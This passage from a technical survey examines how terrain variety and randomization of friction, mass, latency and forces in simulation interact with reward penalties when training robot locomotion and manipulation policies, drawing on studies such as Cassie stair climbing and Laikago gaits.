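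Siekmann and colleagues did not expect varied terrain to be enough. Their first policy to succeed on stairs used a more complex reward and extra inputs, which had seemed necessary. A later ablation showed that neither was. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that terrain can make reward terms redundant, but it appears only in a footnote, which does not list the deleted terms or give the performance with and without them.

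The main experiment varies the terrain instead and keeps the reward fixed. Siekmann and colleagues trained four groups of policies, with five random seeds in each group:

- Policies with memory, trained on stairs.
- Policies without memory, trained on stairs.
- Policies with memory, trained without stairs.
- Policies with memory, trained on stairs, with one extra input that indicates whether stairs are within a metre.

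In 150 simulated trials on a staircase of five steps, each 17 cm high, at a range of walking speeds, the policies trained without stairs could hardly climb at all, though they sometimes got down without falling. The policies with memory that had trained on stairs did best, especially at moderate speeds. Those without memory did poorly despite the same training, so varied terrain was not sufficient on its own, apparently because a blind robot has to remember what its feet have just hit.

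The stair-trained policy lifted its feet much higher than the flat-trained one. It also brought them down more steeply, so a foot moved forward only 14 cm while it was low enough to hit the front of a step. Siekmann and colleagues suspect that this keeps the robot from stubbing its toe hard enough to fall forward. The leg also swung back faster before landing, as it does in humans and running birds, which softens the impact. Training on stairs made a reward for foot height unnecessary and also produced the steep descent and backward swing, which that reward would not have specified.

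The higher steps cost energy. Cost of transport is the energy a robot uses, divided by its weight and the distance it covers. For walking on flat ground at 1 m/s in simulation, Siekmann and colleagues report:

| Policies, all with memory | Mean cost of transport | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without stairs | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Trained on stairs | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Trained on stairs, input set to "no stairs nearby" | 0.39 | 0.03 |
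| Trained on stairs, input set to "stairs nearby" | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Training on stairs raised energy use by about 21 percent, well beyond the variation between seeds. The extra input removed nearly all of this increase. A blind policy has to step high everywhere because a stair could be anywhere, whereas a policy with information that the floor is clear can return to a lower step that uses less energy. The increase therefore comes mainly from the lack of information about where the stairs are. Raising the weight on torque would probably have also lowered the feet near stairs, where the robot needs the height.

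The comparison isolates the effect of terrain well, but it lacks a group trained on flat ground with a clearance reward. Such a group might lift its feet just as high, but it would probably do worse on stairs because it would have no practice landing on a surface that is higher or lower than expected.

On a real outdoor staircase, one of the stair-trained policies succeeded in eight of ten climbs and all ten descents. It also handled logs and curbs, which were not in the simulator. Stairs with open gaps between the steps were still a problem even when the team trained on them, because the policy seems to need a solid face to feel its way up. Training on a type of terrain only helps if the robot can sense enough to deal with it.

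### Terms that harder terrain makes necessary

Harder terrain can also require new reward terms. In *Learning Vision-Based Bipedal Locomotion for Challenging Terrain*, Duan, Pandit and colleagues (2023) trained Cassie with a depth camera on stairs, blocks up to 40 cm high and ridges up to 60 cm high. Only 3 percent of training episodes were on flat ground. They started from the same rhythm-based reward that had been enough for the blind robot, but had to add two terms.

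One of them rewards gentle foot movement. With a_L and a_R as the accelerations of the left and right foot, it is

0.05 × exp(−0.02 (a_L + a_R))

Duan and colleagues added it because training on difficult terrain could produce very fast leg swings. This is probably because a robot that has to step higher must also move its legs faster, unless it slows its rhythm. For example, if a foot rises and falls smoothly within 0.35 seconds, half of Cassie's normal gait cycle, its peak vertical acceleration is about 8 m/s² for a 5 cm lift and about 40 m/s² for a 25 cm lift. The simulator may allow much faster swings than the hardware does.

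Here too the evidence is the designers' report, because the ablations that Duan and colleagues discuss do not include the foot-acceleration term. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, saw leaping and rapid leg movements in a four-legged robot when they trained it on all terrains with speed commands of up to 1 m/s from the start. Limiting commands to 0.5 m/s at first and raising the limit later gave steadier gaits. The fast swings may therefore come from hard terrain combined with high speed commands, in which case a designer could change either the commands or the reward.

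The other new term in the Cassie study is a penalty of 5 whenever the front of a foot hits the terrain. In a controlled comparison, Duan and colleagues trained a policy without this penalty and tested it over 1,000 simulated episodes per terrain setting. It succeeded about as often as the full version, but its feet hit the terrain much more often. It had learned to climb high steps by sliding a foot up the vertical face, and to use such collisions to get information about the ground. The frequent collisions prevented transfer to the real robot.

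Sliding the foot along vertical faces works in nearly every terrain draw, so varying the terrain does not deter it. It could not arise on flat ground, which has no such faces. The blind Cassie policy handled steps of up to 21 cm without a collision penalty, so the problem may appear only with taller obstacles, although the two studies also differ in sensors and network design.

Duan and colleagues credit the choice of terrain, more than extra reward terms, with producing a robust gait that was not aggressive. In their account, stairs limit the length of a step and ridges set its height, so a designer needs no separate term for either. In their work, varied terrain replaced terms that describe the shape of a step but made terms about speed and collisions necessary.

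### Why foot-edge penalties persist

Penalties for stepping too close to an edge have survived even in training on terrain made almost entirely of edges. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *START*, trained a small four-legged robot to cross stepping stones 20 cm wide, beams as narrow as 15 cm and gaps of up to 70 cm. They describe their reward as relatively simple and took most of it from earlier work, but they added this penalty for each foot on the ground:

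| Distance from foot to nearest edge | Penalty per time step |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 cm | 1.5 |
| 2.5 to 5 cm | 0.5 |
| More than 5 cm | 0 |

The maximum reward for matching the commanded speed is also 1.5, so one foot near an edge can cancel it. If the stones are square, only the central quarter of each stone carries no penalty.

The terrain already penalizes a complete miss, because the robot falls into the gap, but it doesn't penalize a near miss. In a simulator with rigid stones, a foot placed one centimetre from the edge may hold just as well as one in the middle. On the real robot, a two-centimetre error in the reconstructed terrain makes the robot fall from the foothold near the edge. Random errors in the simulated foot position or terrain map could add some of this risk, but a penalty for stepping near edges discourages such footholds directly. The penalty also gives the policy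 feedback before the robot falls, which probably helps early in training, when most attempts fail.

SOLO, the stair-climbing humanoid, likewise kept its foothold-edge penalty while training on gaps and stepping stones. Keeping a term is weaker evidence that it is needed than an ablation, since designers may keep terms out of habit. Habit probably doesn't explain the edge penalty in START, though, because Yu and colleagues introduced it themselves.

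### Rough ground as a repair for stiff ankles

Varied terrain can also save a designer from writing a new reward term. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained three humanoid robots to walk in the style of recorded human motion. When they first ran the finished policy on one of them, the Unitree G1, its ankles were too stiff. The stiffness had caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle.

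Zhang and colleagues roughened the ground instead of rewarding soft ankles. Such a reward would have required a designer to define softness and decide how much of it is right at each moment of a step. They assigned random heights of up to 2.5 cm above or below the floor to points 10 cm apart and joined them into a continuous surface. Neighbouring points could differ by up to 5 cm, which gave slopes of up to 27 degrees, so the feet landed at many different angles. To protect the human style of walking, they introduced the roughness only halfway through the first training stage.

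They give no stumbling rates from before and after the change, and they do not say that it allowed them to delete a term. The G1 is the only one of the three robots with a foot-clearance reward, which has a target height of 6 cm, and the only one trained on rough terrain. All three imitate recorded human steps, which already include some foot lift, so the two Atlas robots may not have needed either the reward or the terrain. The designers evidently kept the G1's clearance reward despite adding a few centimetres of roughness. They did leave it out of one part of the later training, in which the robot follows arbitrary speed commands, but they do not attribute that choice to the terrain.

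### When terrain makes a penalty wrong

Wu and colleagues penalize the squared vertical speed of the body, with a weight of −2.0, to discourage bouncing. Once the robot walks stably, they let this weight decay to zero, because the body has to move up and down on uneven ground and the penalty interferes with learning.

The conflict is large on the steepest stairs, which rise 25.7 cm for every 31 cm of depth. A robot climbing them at 1 m/s, the highest commanded speed on stairs, moves upwards at an average of 0.83 m/s. At the original weight, the penalty would be about 1.4 per time step, while tracking the commanded speed perfectly earns only 1.0. At half that speed, the penalty would fall to about 0.34, so the term would favour climbing slowly or not at all.

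The terrain does not replace the penalty here. Stairs do not stop a robot from bouncing, but they cause the penalty to apply to climbing as well. After the penalty's weight reaches zero, other terms have to keep the body steady, including penalties on rocking, abrupt commands and deviations from a set body height. A small term that encourages foot clearance also remains. Wu and colleagues also loosened the speed-tracking term on difficult ground, raising its tolerance setting from 0.25 on flat ground to as much as 0.75 among obstacles.

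The designers give a clear reason for the decay, but the ablations in their appendix don't test it; they cover the speed commands and the tracking tolerance. Keeping the penalty can also work. RMA kept a weight of −2.0 on bumpy ground, where a robot limited to 0.35 m/s rarely needs much vertical speed. SOLO kept the term on stairs but set its weight to −0.25. On the steep climb above, the penalty would be about 0.17 per time step, while tracking the commanded speed earns up to 3.0, so the robot would still have a good incentive to climb.

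## Which penalties can randomized friction, mass and latency replace?

Randomized friction mainly affects the need for a foot-slip penalty, randomized mass the need for penalties on leaning, and randomized latency the need for an action-rate penalty. Each randomization can replace its penalty only for behaviour that fails at some of the simulated values.

### Friction and foot slip

A foot grips the floor as long as the horizontal force on it stays below the friction coefficient times the vertical force. If the simulator has only one friction value, a policy can learn to push off just below that limit, and the real robot then slips on a slightly smoother floor. Designers usually discourage this with a foot-slip penalty.

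Random friction deters gaits that need a lot of grip. With uniform draws from SOLO's range, a gait that needs a friction coefficient of 0.7 slips on 25 percent of the simulated floors. A gait that needs only 0.5 never slips, so the range does not push the policy toward gaits that need even less grip. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) uses a much wider range, 0.01 to 3.0. That range would deter the gait that needs 0.7 slightly less, because the gait would slip on only 23 percent of the floors.

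Shuffling is harder to deter with randomization. Dragging a foot takes energy in proportion to the friction coefficient, so it takes less on slippery floors and more on rough ones. If the range is symmetric around the original value, the average energy and the policy's incentive to shuffle stay the same. This may be one reason RMA and SOLO kept their slip penalties. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), which trains a robot to walk along narrow beams, also combines a slip penalty with randomized dynamics.

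Some sliding is useful, though. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a 51 cm humanoid to play one-against-one soccer, with floor friction randomized between 0.5 and 1.0. It learned to turn by spinning on the corner of one foot. The real robot turned four times as fast as the manufacturer's scripted controller and 11 percent slower than in simulation. This way of turning worked across the friction range and on the real floor, but a heavy slip penalty might have prevented the robot from learning it.

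How the simulator draws friction also matters. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* points out a flaw in Isaac Lab's default procedure, which draws static and sliding friction independently, then lowers the sliding value to match the static one if it is higher. When both have the same range, the two values are equal in half of the draws, and in those draws a wheel that starts to slide loses no grip. The bicycle team draws sliding friction first and then a static value above it. For their range of 0.5 to 1.2, this raises the average drop from static to sliding friction from about 0.12 to 0.18, which should make sliding riskier in training. Their reward has no term for wheel slip.

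### Mass and balance margins

A policy that always trains with the same body can balance with almost no margin, for example by leaning until its centre of mass is just inside the edge of its foot. Designers usually discourage this with a penalty on tilt. Randomly shifting the centre of mass makes some of these leans fail.

Suppose a robot stands still and can't step to recover, and its centre of mass shifts sideways by up to 3 cm either way, as in SOLO. With a margin of 1 cm on one side, it falls in a third of the draws. With a margin of 3 cm it never falls, so standing straighter brings no further benefit under the randomization. The range therefore sets a minimum margin, whereas a tilt penalty keeps rewarding a more upright posture.

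The soccer robot needed an explicit reward for staying upright. In simulation it often leaned forward, which made its gait faster, but the real robot then tended to lose its balance and fall. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore rewarded it for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. They also attached a random mass of up to 0.5 kg to the torso of the 3.5 kg robot, pushed it every one to three seconds, and varied the orientation of its motion sensor by up to 2 degrees. They do not say which of these randomizations were already in place when they noticed the lean.

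The random mass was probably too small to replace the upright reward. If the full 0.5 kg sits 5 cm in front of the robot's centre of mass, it moves the combined centre by about 6 mm, whereas a lean of 11.5 degrees moves a centre of mass 25 cm above the ground by 5 cm. Mass may also have been the wrong parameter to vary. The team did not randomize motor strength, although a fast forward lean needs strong, well-timed steps to catch the body. The simulator treated the motors as ideal, but the real robot's behaviour depended so heavily on battery charge that it could play for only five to ten minutes at a time.

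### Latency and rapid commands

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapidly changing signals to earn more task reward, and that the usual remedy is an action-rate penalty. Random latency can partly replace this penalty, because a strong correction that is stable at one delay can be unstable at another.

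Suppose a joint has an error x, and at each step the policy commands a correction of k times the error it measures. If the correction takes effect d steps late, then

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k x(t − d)

With no delay, k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 both halve the size of the error at every step. With k = 0.5 the error approaches zero from one side, while with k = 1.5 the correction overshoots and the error changes sign each time. A reward that depends only on the size of the error is therefore the same for both, but an action-rate penalty is larger for k = 1.5 because, after the first command, the squared change between commands is 81 times as large.

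Now let the correction arrive one step late, with k = 1.5 and a starting error of 1:

1. The error stays at 1 for a step because no correction has arrived yet.
2. The first correction arrives and moves the error to −0.5.
3. The next correction, which the policy also based on an error of 1, pushes the joint further the same way, to −2.
4. The policy measures this larger error and responds with a larger correction, which again arrives late.

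The swings keep growing. The table shows how the size of the error changes per step in the long run:

| Delay in steps | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | Largest stable k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.50 | × 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | × 0.71 | × 1.22 | 1 |
| 2 | × 0.94 | × 1.30 | 0.62 |

If training includes delays from zero to two steps, the policy with k = 1.5 loses control of the joint in some episodes, so the weaker correction earns a higher average reward. The action-rate penalty also favours the weaker correction, so latency randomization and the penalty can partly substitute for each other.

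Simulating a realistic but fixed delay is not enough. If the delay is always one step, a policy that remembers its last command can allow for the correction still on its way:

u(t) = −(x(t) + u(t − 1))

With a one-step delay, the policy's command removes the whole error as soon as it takes effect. If the real delay is zero, the policy still treats its previous correction as pending, although it has already taken effect, and the error grows by 62 percent per step. If the delay is two steps, the error grows by 32 percent per step. Multiplying the command by 0.4 makes the response stable at all three delays, but slower at a one-step delay.

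The soccer robot trained with delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds, or 0.4 to 2 of its control steps. The jumping robot trained with a delay of 0 to 40 milliseconds, set for each episode, that varied by up to 5 milliseconds either way at each step. Varying the delay within an episode matters for policies with memory, which could otherwise identify the delay and return to the stronger response. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), latency was the only randomized quantity that improved a four-legged robot's robustness, which is some direct evidence that it matters more than other parameters.

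Random latency can replace only part of the action-rate penalty. It does not discourage a motor from buzzing in a fixed rhythm that is independent of sensor readings, since a delay only shifts the rhythm in time. It also does not favour the smoother of two responses if both are stable across the latency range.

### Motor strength and speed

Varying motor strength can replace a light effort penalty, but it is less clear that it makes an action-rate penalty unnecessary. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports successful transfer to a four-legged robot with only the joint controllers' gains randomized in the dynamics. The reward still penalized both the change in joint targets and the change in that change:

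c₁ (qₜ − qₜ₋₁)² + c₂ (qₜ − 2qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂)²

The bicycle team found no clear benefit from randomizing these gains.

Limits on how fast a motor can follow a command are more closely related to smoothness. In *No Eyes, No Problem*, Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) taught a four-fingered robot hand to rotate two balls in its palm by touch. Their reward had one term for keeping the balls in the hand and another for each time the balls swapped places. They kept this reward the same throughout, so no change in a smoothness penalty could explain the results.

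One version was trained with random friction and ball mass. A second also had a limit on how far the joint targets could move per step, drawn for each episode from 30 to 100 percent of the motors' rated speed. A third added random failures of the touch sensors. On the real hand, the limit was fixed at 53 percent for all three.

| Randomization in training | Rotations per second in simulation | Full rotations on the real hand | Seconds until a ball dropped |
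|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and mass | 0.96 | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| Friction, mass and speed limit | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| Friction, mass, speed limit and sensor failures | 0.42 | 34.75 | 94.8 |

With friction and mass randomized, the hand still made large, abrupt movements that the real motors could not follow. Adding the random speed limit made the commands smoother without a penalty, but the real hand still dropped a ball within ten seconds in every trial. The policy depended too heavily on its touch sensors, which a smoothness penalty would not have fixed either.

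The experiment does not show how much of the smoothing came from varying the speed limit. Deshmukh and colleagues did not train a version with a fixed speed limit, so the improvement may have come from a more accurate simulator. The real hand also had a speed limit that was absent from the first version's training, which probably made that version's result worse.

### What the bicycle experiment tested

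The bicycle robot that vibrated and fell when trained without randomization had smoothness terms in its reward. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* penalizes joint speed, joint power, and changes in the commands to the steering fork, the rear wheel and the two body joints. The versions with and without randomization used the same training parameters, so their action-rate penalties were presumably identical.

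The simulated scores did not predict the vibration. On the hardest terrain, the unrandomized version survived 88 percent of runs and the randomized version survived 78 percent, although the unrandomized version was slightly slower on average. Each version was trained only once.

These action-rate penalties did not prevent the vibration on their own. The result doesn't show whether randomization would have made them unnecessary, because every version was trained with them. The penalties were also small, so heavier ones might have stopped the vibration without randomization. If both body joints' targets jumped by 1.5 radians at every step, the penalty would be about 0.008, compared with a reward of up to 1.2 for driving along the trail.

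Latency cannot explain the difference, because the bicycle team did not vary it. They randomized friction, mass, centre of mass, joint friction, pushes and starting conditions. The version without randomization also trained without sensor noise, and the lack of noise seems a more likely cause of the vibration than constant friction or mass. A policy trained only on perfect readings can react strongly to tiny changes in them, and sensor noise then makes the real bicycle shake.

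Sensor noise in training may make an action-rate penalty more effective. With perfect readings, a robot at rest sends constant commands, so the penalty is zero however strongly the policy would respond to an error. If each reading has independent noise with variance σ² and the policy multiplies the reading by k, the expected squared difference between successive commands is 2k²σ², so training can lower the penalty by reducing k. In that case the engineer needs both the noise and the penalty.

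### Random forces instead of random parameters

A team can also avoid choosing a range for each parameter by adding random torques to the joints during training, as Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) did in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*. The extra torque changed at every joint-controller update in half of the simulated robots and stayed constant for an episode in the other half.

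The changing torque makes a joint reach its target earlier or later than expected, which imitates variation in delay, friction and inertia. The constant torque imitates a payload or a badly calibrated joint. If the joint controller has stiffness K, an extra torque τ moves the joint's resting position by τ/K. For the four-legged robot ANYmal C, with K = 80, a torque of 20 newton-metres moves the resting position by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

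Campanaro and colleagues compared this method with extensive randomization plus a learned model of the motors. They tested the policies in a different simulator on 50 random staircases, varying one condition at a time. Policies trained with random torques performed about as well as those trained with extensive randomization and the motor model, and sometimes better, even though the random-torque training used only one body mass and one friction value. The constant torques mattered most for payloads. With only the changing torques, success under varying body mass was much lower. Policies trained with both kinds of torque also worked on the real ANYmal C and on the smaller A1.

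The gait depends on where the random forces act. When the team applied them to ANYmal's body instead of its joints, even small forces led it to bounce on all four legs at once. This gait resisted pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot. The team fixed this by moving the forces to the joints. Another designer might have added a penalty on vertical motion instead.

The paper does not list its reward terms, so it cannot show whether random forces replaced any penalties. *HiLo* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to a 55 kg humanoid and does list its reward terms. It used random forces in place of the long list of randomized parameters, but kept the usual penalties on foot slip, hard footfalls, energy use and abrupt commands, alongside a reward for matching a recorded walk.

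They also added random lag, because the humanoid's loaded leg motors respond late. Each new joint target is a random fraction β of the latest command plus 1 − β of the previous target. If β stays constant and the command alternates at every step, a fraction β/(2 − β) of the alternation reaches the motor, which is a third at β = 0.5 and a ninth at β = 0.2. A steady command eventually reaches the motor in full. Rapid switching therefore brings less benefit in training, much as it would with an action-rate penalty.

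By contrast, Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that larger random torques made the policy more robust but its commands less smooth, presumably because it had to react to more disturbances. They settled on torques of up to 10 percent of each motor's maximum. An engineer who increases the random torques may need to strengthen the action-rate penalty.

### Penalties that protect the hardware

Randomization could not have replaced the soccer robot's penalty on knee loads. The robot's fast gaits and kicks put so much stress on the knees that the gears broke. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore penalized knee loads above 5 newton-metres, adding up the excess over time. The simulated motors could produce only 4.1 newton-metres, so the penalty mainly targeted the impact of the foot against the ball or the floor. With this penalty and the upright reward, the robots rarely broke their knee gears and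 still played well.

Varying the physics would not have helped with the gears, just as it would not have helped with the cart's plastic wheel, because neither part breaks in simulation. Making the simulated gears breakable would help only if they broke soon enough to affect training. Ségas and colleagues describe this difficulty for heat, where motors warm up far too slowly for reinforcement learning to connect an action to its consequences. Gears presumably wear out even more slowly. A penalty on the load or the predicted temperature gives the policy an immediate signal.

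Foot-impact penalties remain for the same reason. *HiLo* penalizes impact forces starting at 550, which is close to the robot's weight if the unit is newtons, and gives long-term operation as one of its reasons. The beam-walking robot's reward also penalizes touchdown impact.

Joint limits need similar protection because a simulated joint can rest against its end stop without damage at any friction or mass. *HiLo*'s humanoid tended to drive its joints to their limits while imitating the recorded walk, so *HiLo* ended an episode whenever a joint passed 95 percent of its limit. The beam-walking robot has a joint-limit penalty instead, weighted −10, compared with −0.05 for abrupt commands.

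Limits can also create exploits. The bicycle team noticed that when they set a joint speed limit in the simulator, its physics engine enforced the limit with artificial forces, which a policy could learn to use whatever the friction or mass. They removed the limit from the physics engine and instead ended the episode when a joint moved too fast, so they needed no extra randomization or reward term.

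### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains policies with and without a particular penalty, both with and without randomization. The bicycle and robot-hand experiments both change the randomization, but the bicycle experiment always keeps the action-rate penalties and the robot-hand experiment never includes a smoothness penalty. Haarnoja and colleagues found that their robot fell every step or two when they removed randomization and pushes together, but they describe their reward ablations separately.

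*Athena-WBC* (2026) tests the effect of smoothness penalties on humanoids that imitate recorded motions. Without the penalties, the policy followed unfamiliar motions more successfully, but its commands were less smooth, with more high-frequency energy in 4,309 of 4,319 recordings. The experiment compares ways of making commands smooth, so it cannot show whether wider randomization would have reduced the need for the penalties.

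For latency, the missing experiment would train four policies, with fixed or random delay and with or without the action-rate penalty. If random delay replaces the penalty, removing the penalty should cause much more shaking on the real robot after training with fixed delay than after training with random delay.

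## Why can heavy randomization call for more cautious weights?

Randomized training maximizes average reward across conditions, and a policy can sometimes raise that average by sacrificing performance in the hardest ones. A wider range adds more such conditions, so a fall penalty that used to keep the robot careful may become too light. With a heavier penalty, the same wide range makes the robot slow instead.

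### A robot that picks one speed

Suppose a robot has to choose one speed v for every floor because it can't sense friction. It earns v, falls if v is more than twice the friction coefficient, and pays C for a fall. It keeps the reward for speed even when it falls, and its top speed is the highest that any floor in the range allows. If friction is uniform between a and b, the expected score for speeds between 2a and 2b is

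v − C (v/2 − a) / (b − a)

This is a straight line in v, so the best speed is always at one end. At 2a the robot never falls, and at 2b it falls on practically every floor. The safe speed is better if C is greater than 2(b − a), so a wider range needs a larger penalty.

| Friction range | Penalty needed for caution | Actual penalty C | Best speed | Floors where the robot falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
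| 0.4 to 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 | None |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.8 | All |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | None |

With C = 2, widening the range leads the robot to run at 2.8 and fall on every floor, because that earns 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, while slowing down enough for the most slippery floor would earn only 0.4. Raising the penalty to 2.5 reduces the reward for running and falling to 0.3, so the robot becomes cautious again, but at half its original speed.

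A robot that gains from falling every time is an extreme case. In most robot training, a fall ends the episode, so the robot also loses any later reward. Suppose instead that it earns v only on floors where it stays upright. The best speed is then the higher of b − C/2 and 2a, and the penalty needed to prevent all falls is 2b − 4a. This penalty also rises, from 0.8 to 2.0, when the range widens.

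The robot now gives up on some floors instead of all of them. With C = 1, it moves at 0.8 on the narrower range and never falls. On the wider range, it moves at 0.9 and falls on the most slippery 21 percent of floors. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) warns about this kind of result, noting that optimizing the average can be unacceptable if the robot must also perform well in conditions that contribute little to that average.

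### What randomization did to Laikago

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues measured the effect of randomization on the speed of a real robot, the four-legged Laikago. They trained it to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, and to pace, moving the two legs on each side together. The reward compared the robot with a rough sketch of the desired gait:

r = 0.4 × (match of joint angles) + 0.3 × (match of position) + 0.3 × (match of body orientation)

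Each match is at most 1, and there are no penalties. The randomized version varied mass by 20 percent either way, inertia by 50 percent, and the stiffness of the joint controllers by 20 newton-metres per radian around a default of 40. It also added latency of up to 20 milliseconds.

In both simulation and on the real robot, the trot reached 0.9 m/s with randomization and 1.1 m/s without it. Xie and colleagues report no change in the reward, so the slower trot reflects a conservative policy rather than more conservative weights. The reward does little to discourage a slow trot, because a robot that falls behind the sketched motion can still earn up to 0.7 of the maximum 1.0 if it moves its joints and holds its body correctly.

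Laikago policies trained without the randomization transferred directly to the real robot. It carried an extra 10 kg while trotting and an extra 8 kg while pacing. Both gaits tolerated 16 milliseconds of latency, more than the robot's own latency, which was typically under 4 milliseconds.

Randomization also did not fix two poor designs, which failed on the real robot with and without it. One was a pacing policy that received no estimate of the body's velocity, and the other was a trotting policy with joint controllers four times as stiff as the default. The pacing robot often fell sideways because it could not control its sideways speed, and training it with sideways pushes did not help. The stiff robot sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the policy acted as if the foot were already on the ground.

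These two designs also show how randomization affected robustness. The table gives the largest disturbance each version survived for more than ten seconds in simulation, averaged over three policies.

| Disturbance | Pacing without velocity input, fixed physics | The same, randomized | Stiff trotting, fixed physics | The same, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 18 kg | 9 kg | 18 kg | 8 kg |
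| Latency | 12 ms | 38 ms | 17 ms | 41 ms |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N | 18 N | 12 N |
| Uphill slope | 4° | 4° | 10° | 12° |
| Downhill slope | 7° | 9° | 5° | 1° |

Tolerance to latency more than doubled, but both robots withstood pushes less well. They also carried less extra mass, even though mass was also randomized. The mass result is much clearer for pacing, because the three stiff trotting policies trained on fixed physics differed widely. Xie and colleagues think the policies gave up other abilities in order to handle delays that the real robot did not have. They do not report the same tests for the default trot after randomization, so it is unclear whether the robot that slowed to 0.9 m/s also became less robust.

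Randomizing only latency worked better. Default policies failed when latency exceeded 17 milliseconds, but a policy trained with only latency randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, tolerated 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient in their setting, and that engineers should randomize only the parameters that cause trouble. They tested moderate gaits on one robot and expect larger simulation errors to matter in running or jumping.

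### How width affects other robots

Racing drones show a steadier trade-off between speed and safety. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone at four levels of randomization. They used the same reward throughout: progress towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation and 10 points for a crash. A 3-inch drone earns about 10 points in a second and a half of simulated flight, so an early crash reduces its total reward mostly through lost flying time.

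| Variation in each parameter | 3-inch drone, simulated crashes | 3-inch drone, real speed | 5-inch drone, simulated crashes | 5-inch drone, real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | Failed | 2.0% | Failed |
| ±10% | 0.3% | 7.1 m/s | 1.5% | 8.7 m/s |
| ±20% | 0.0% | 6.5 m/s | 0.3% | 8.1 m/s |
| ±30% | 0.0% | 6.4 m/s | 0.1% | 7.0 m/s |

Some randomization was essential, since the drones trained without it missed a gate within the first 13 on every real flight. Increasing it from 10 to 30 percent slowed the larger drone by about a fifth. Speed doesn't fully measure success, though, since the 5-inch drone flew more slowly at 20 percent than at 10 percent but passed slightly more gates.

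Ferede and colleagues also trained one controller on ranges broad enough to cover both drones. In simulation, it flew faster than the 30 percent controllers on both drones but crashed more often, in 5.4 percent of flights with the 3-inch drone and 1.2 percent with the 5-inch drone. This resembles the reckless robot in the friction example. But the broad ranges were not centred on either drone, so their width may not be the only reason for the difference.

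The most direct recent comparison of ranges on a humanoid is in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. In it, Cha, Cha and colleagues trained TOCABI, a 100 kg robot, with three sets of ranges:

| Quantity | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, relative to default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Mass of each body part, relative to default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
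| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The errors in sideways speed and turning were about the same for all three. The reference figure matches the paper's test at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s in a simulator not used for training, so the high error with narrow ranges may come from poor transfer between simulators. The error measure also doesn't distinguish walking too slowly from walking too fast, so it can't show that conservative behaviour caused the rise with wide ranges.

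A wide randomization range can also hurt performance because it makes the task harder to learn. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, without randomization and with four randomization ranges. The narrowest range scaled mass by 0.85 to 1.15 and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8. They then tested the policies on fixed sets of simulators, some with physics close to the original and some with physics further from it.

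Widening the randomization range did not steadily improve results, even when the wider range included the test conditions and the narrower one did not. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, a policy trained with narrow randomization did well on physics outside its training range. Hamed and colleagues explain that wide ranges leave less practice for each kind of physics. In that case, longer training or a larger network might help more than changing the reward weights. The researchers tested only in simulation and reported the best of several training runs, so their results don't show how often a run goes wrong.

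Randomization doesn't always make a robot slower. On the easiest simulated trails in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, the randomized policy averaged 2.74 m/s and the unrandomized one 2.41 m/s, with nearly equal survival. On the hardest trails, their speeds were almost identical. Each policy was trained once, so the difference on the easy trails may be partly chance, but these results don't show that randomization made the bicycle more cautious.

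### Changing the weights

None of these studies reports changing a reward weight to make up for randomization. Cha and colleagues instead adjusted the randomization ranges, looking for a balance between robustness and accuracy. Ferede and colleagues came closest by recommending new reward terms to balance risk against speed, though they did not test them. They recommended these terms because the drones flew too far from the edges of the gates, so the best simulated lap took 1.6 seconds when the theoretical optimum was 1.07.

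The friction example shows what each remedy could do. It starts with the wide range and C = 2.5, where the robot moves at a speed of only 0.4.

| Change | Best speed | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | Never |
| Raise the weight on speed by 5 percent | 2.8 | On every floor |
| Lower the fall penalty to 2.3 | 2.8 | On every floor |
| Narrow the range to 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.8 | Never in training, but on any real floor with friction below 0.4 |
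| Tell the policy the friction | 1.6 on average | Never |

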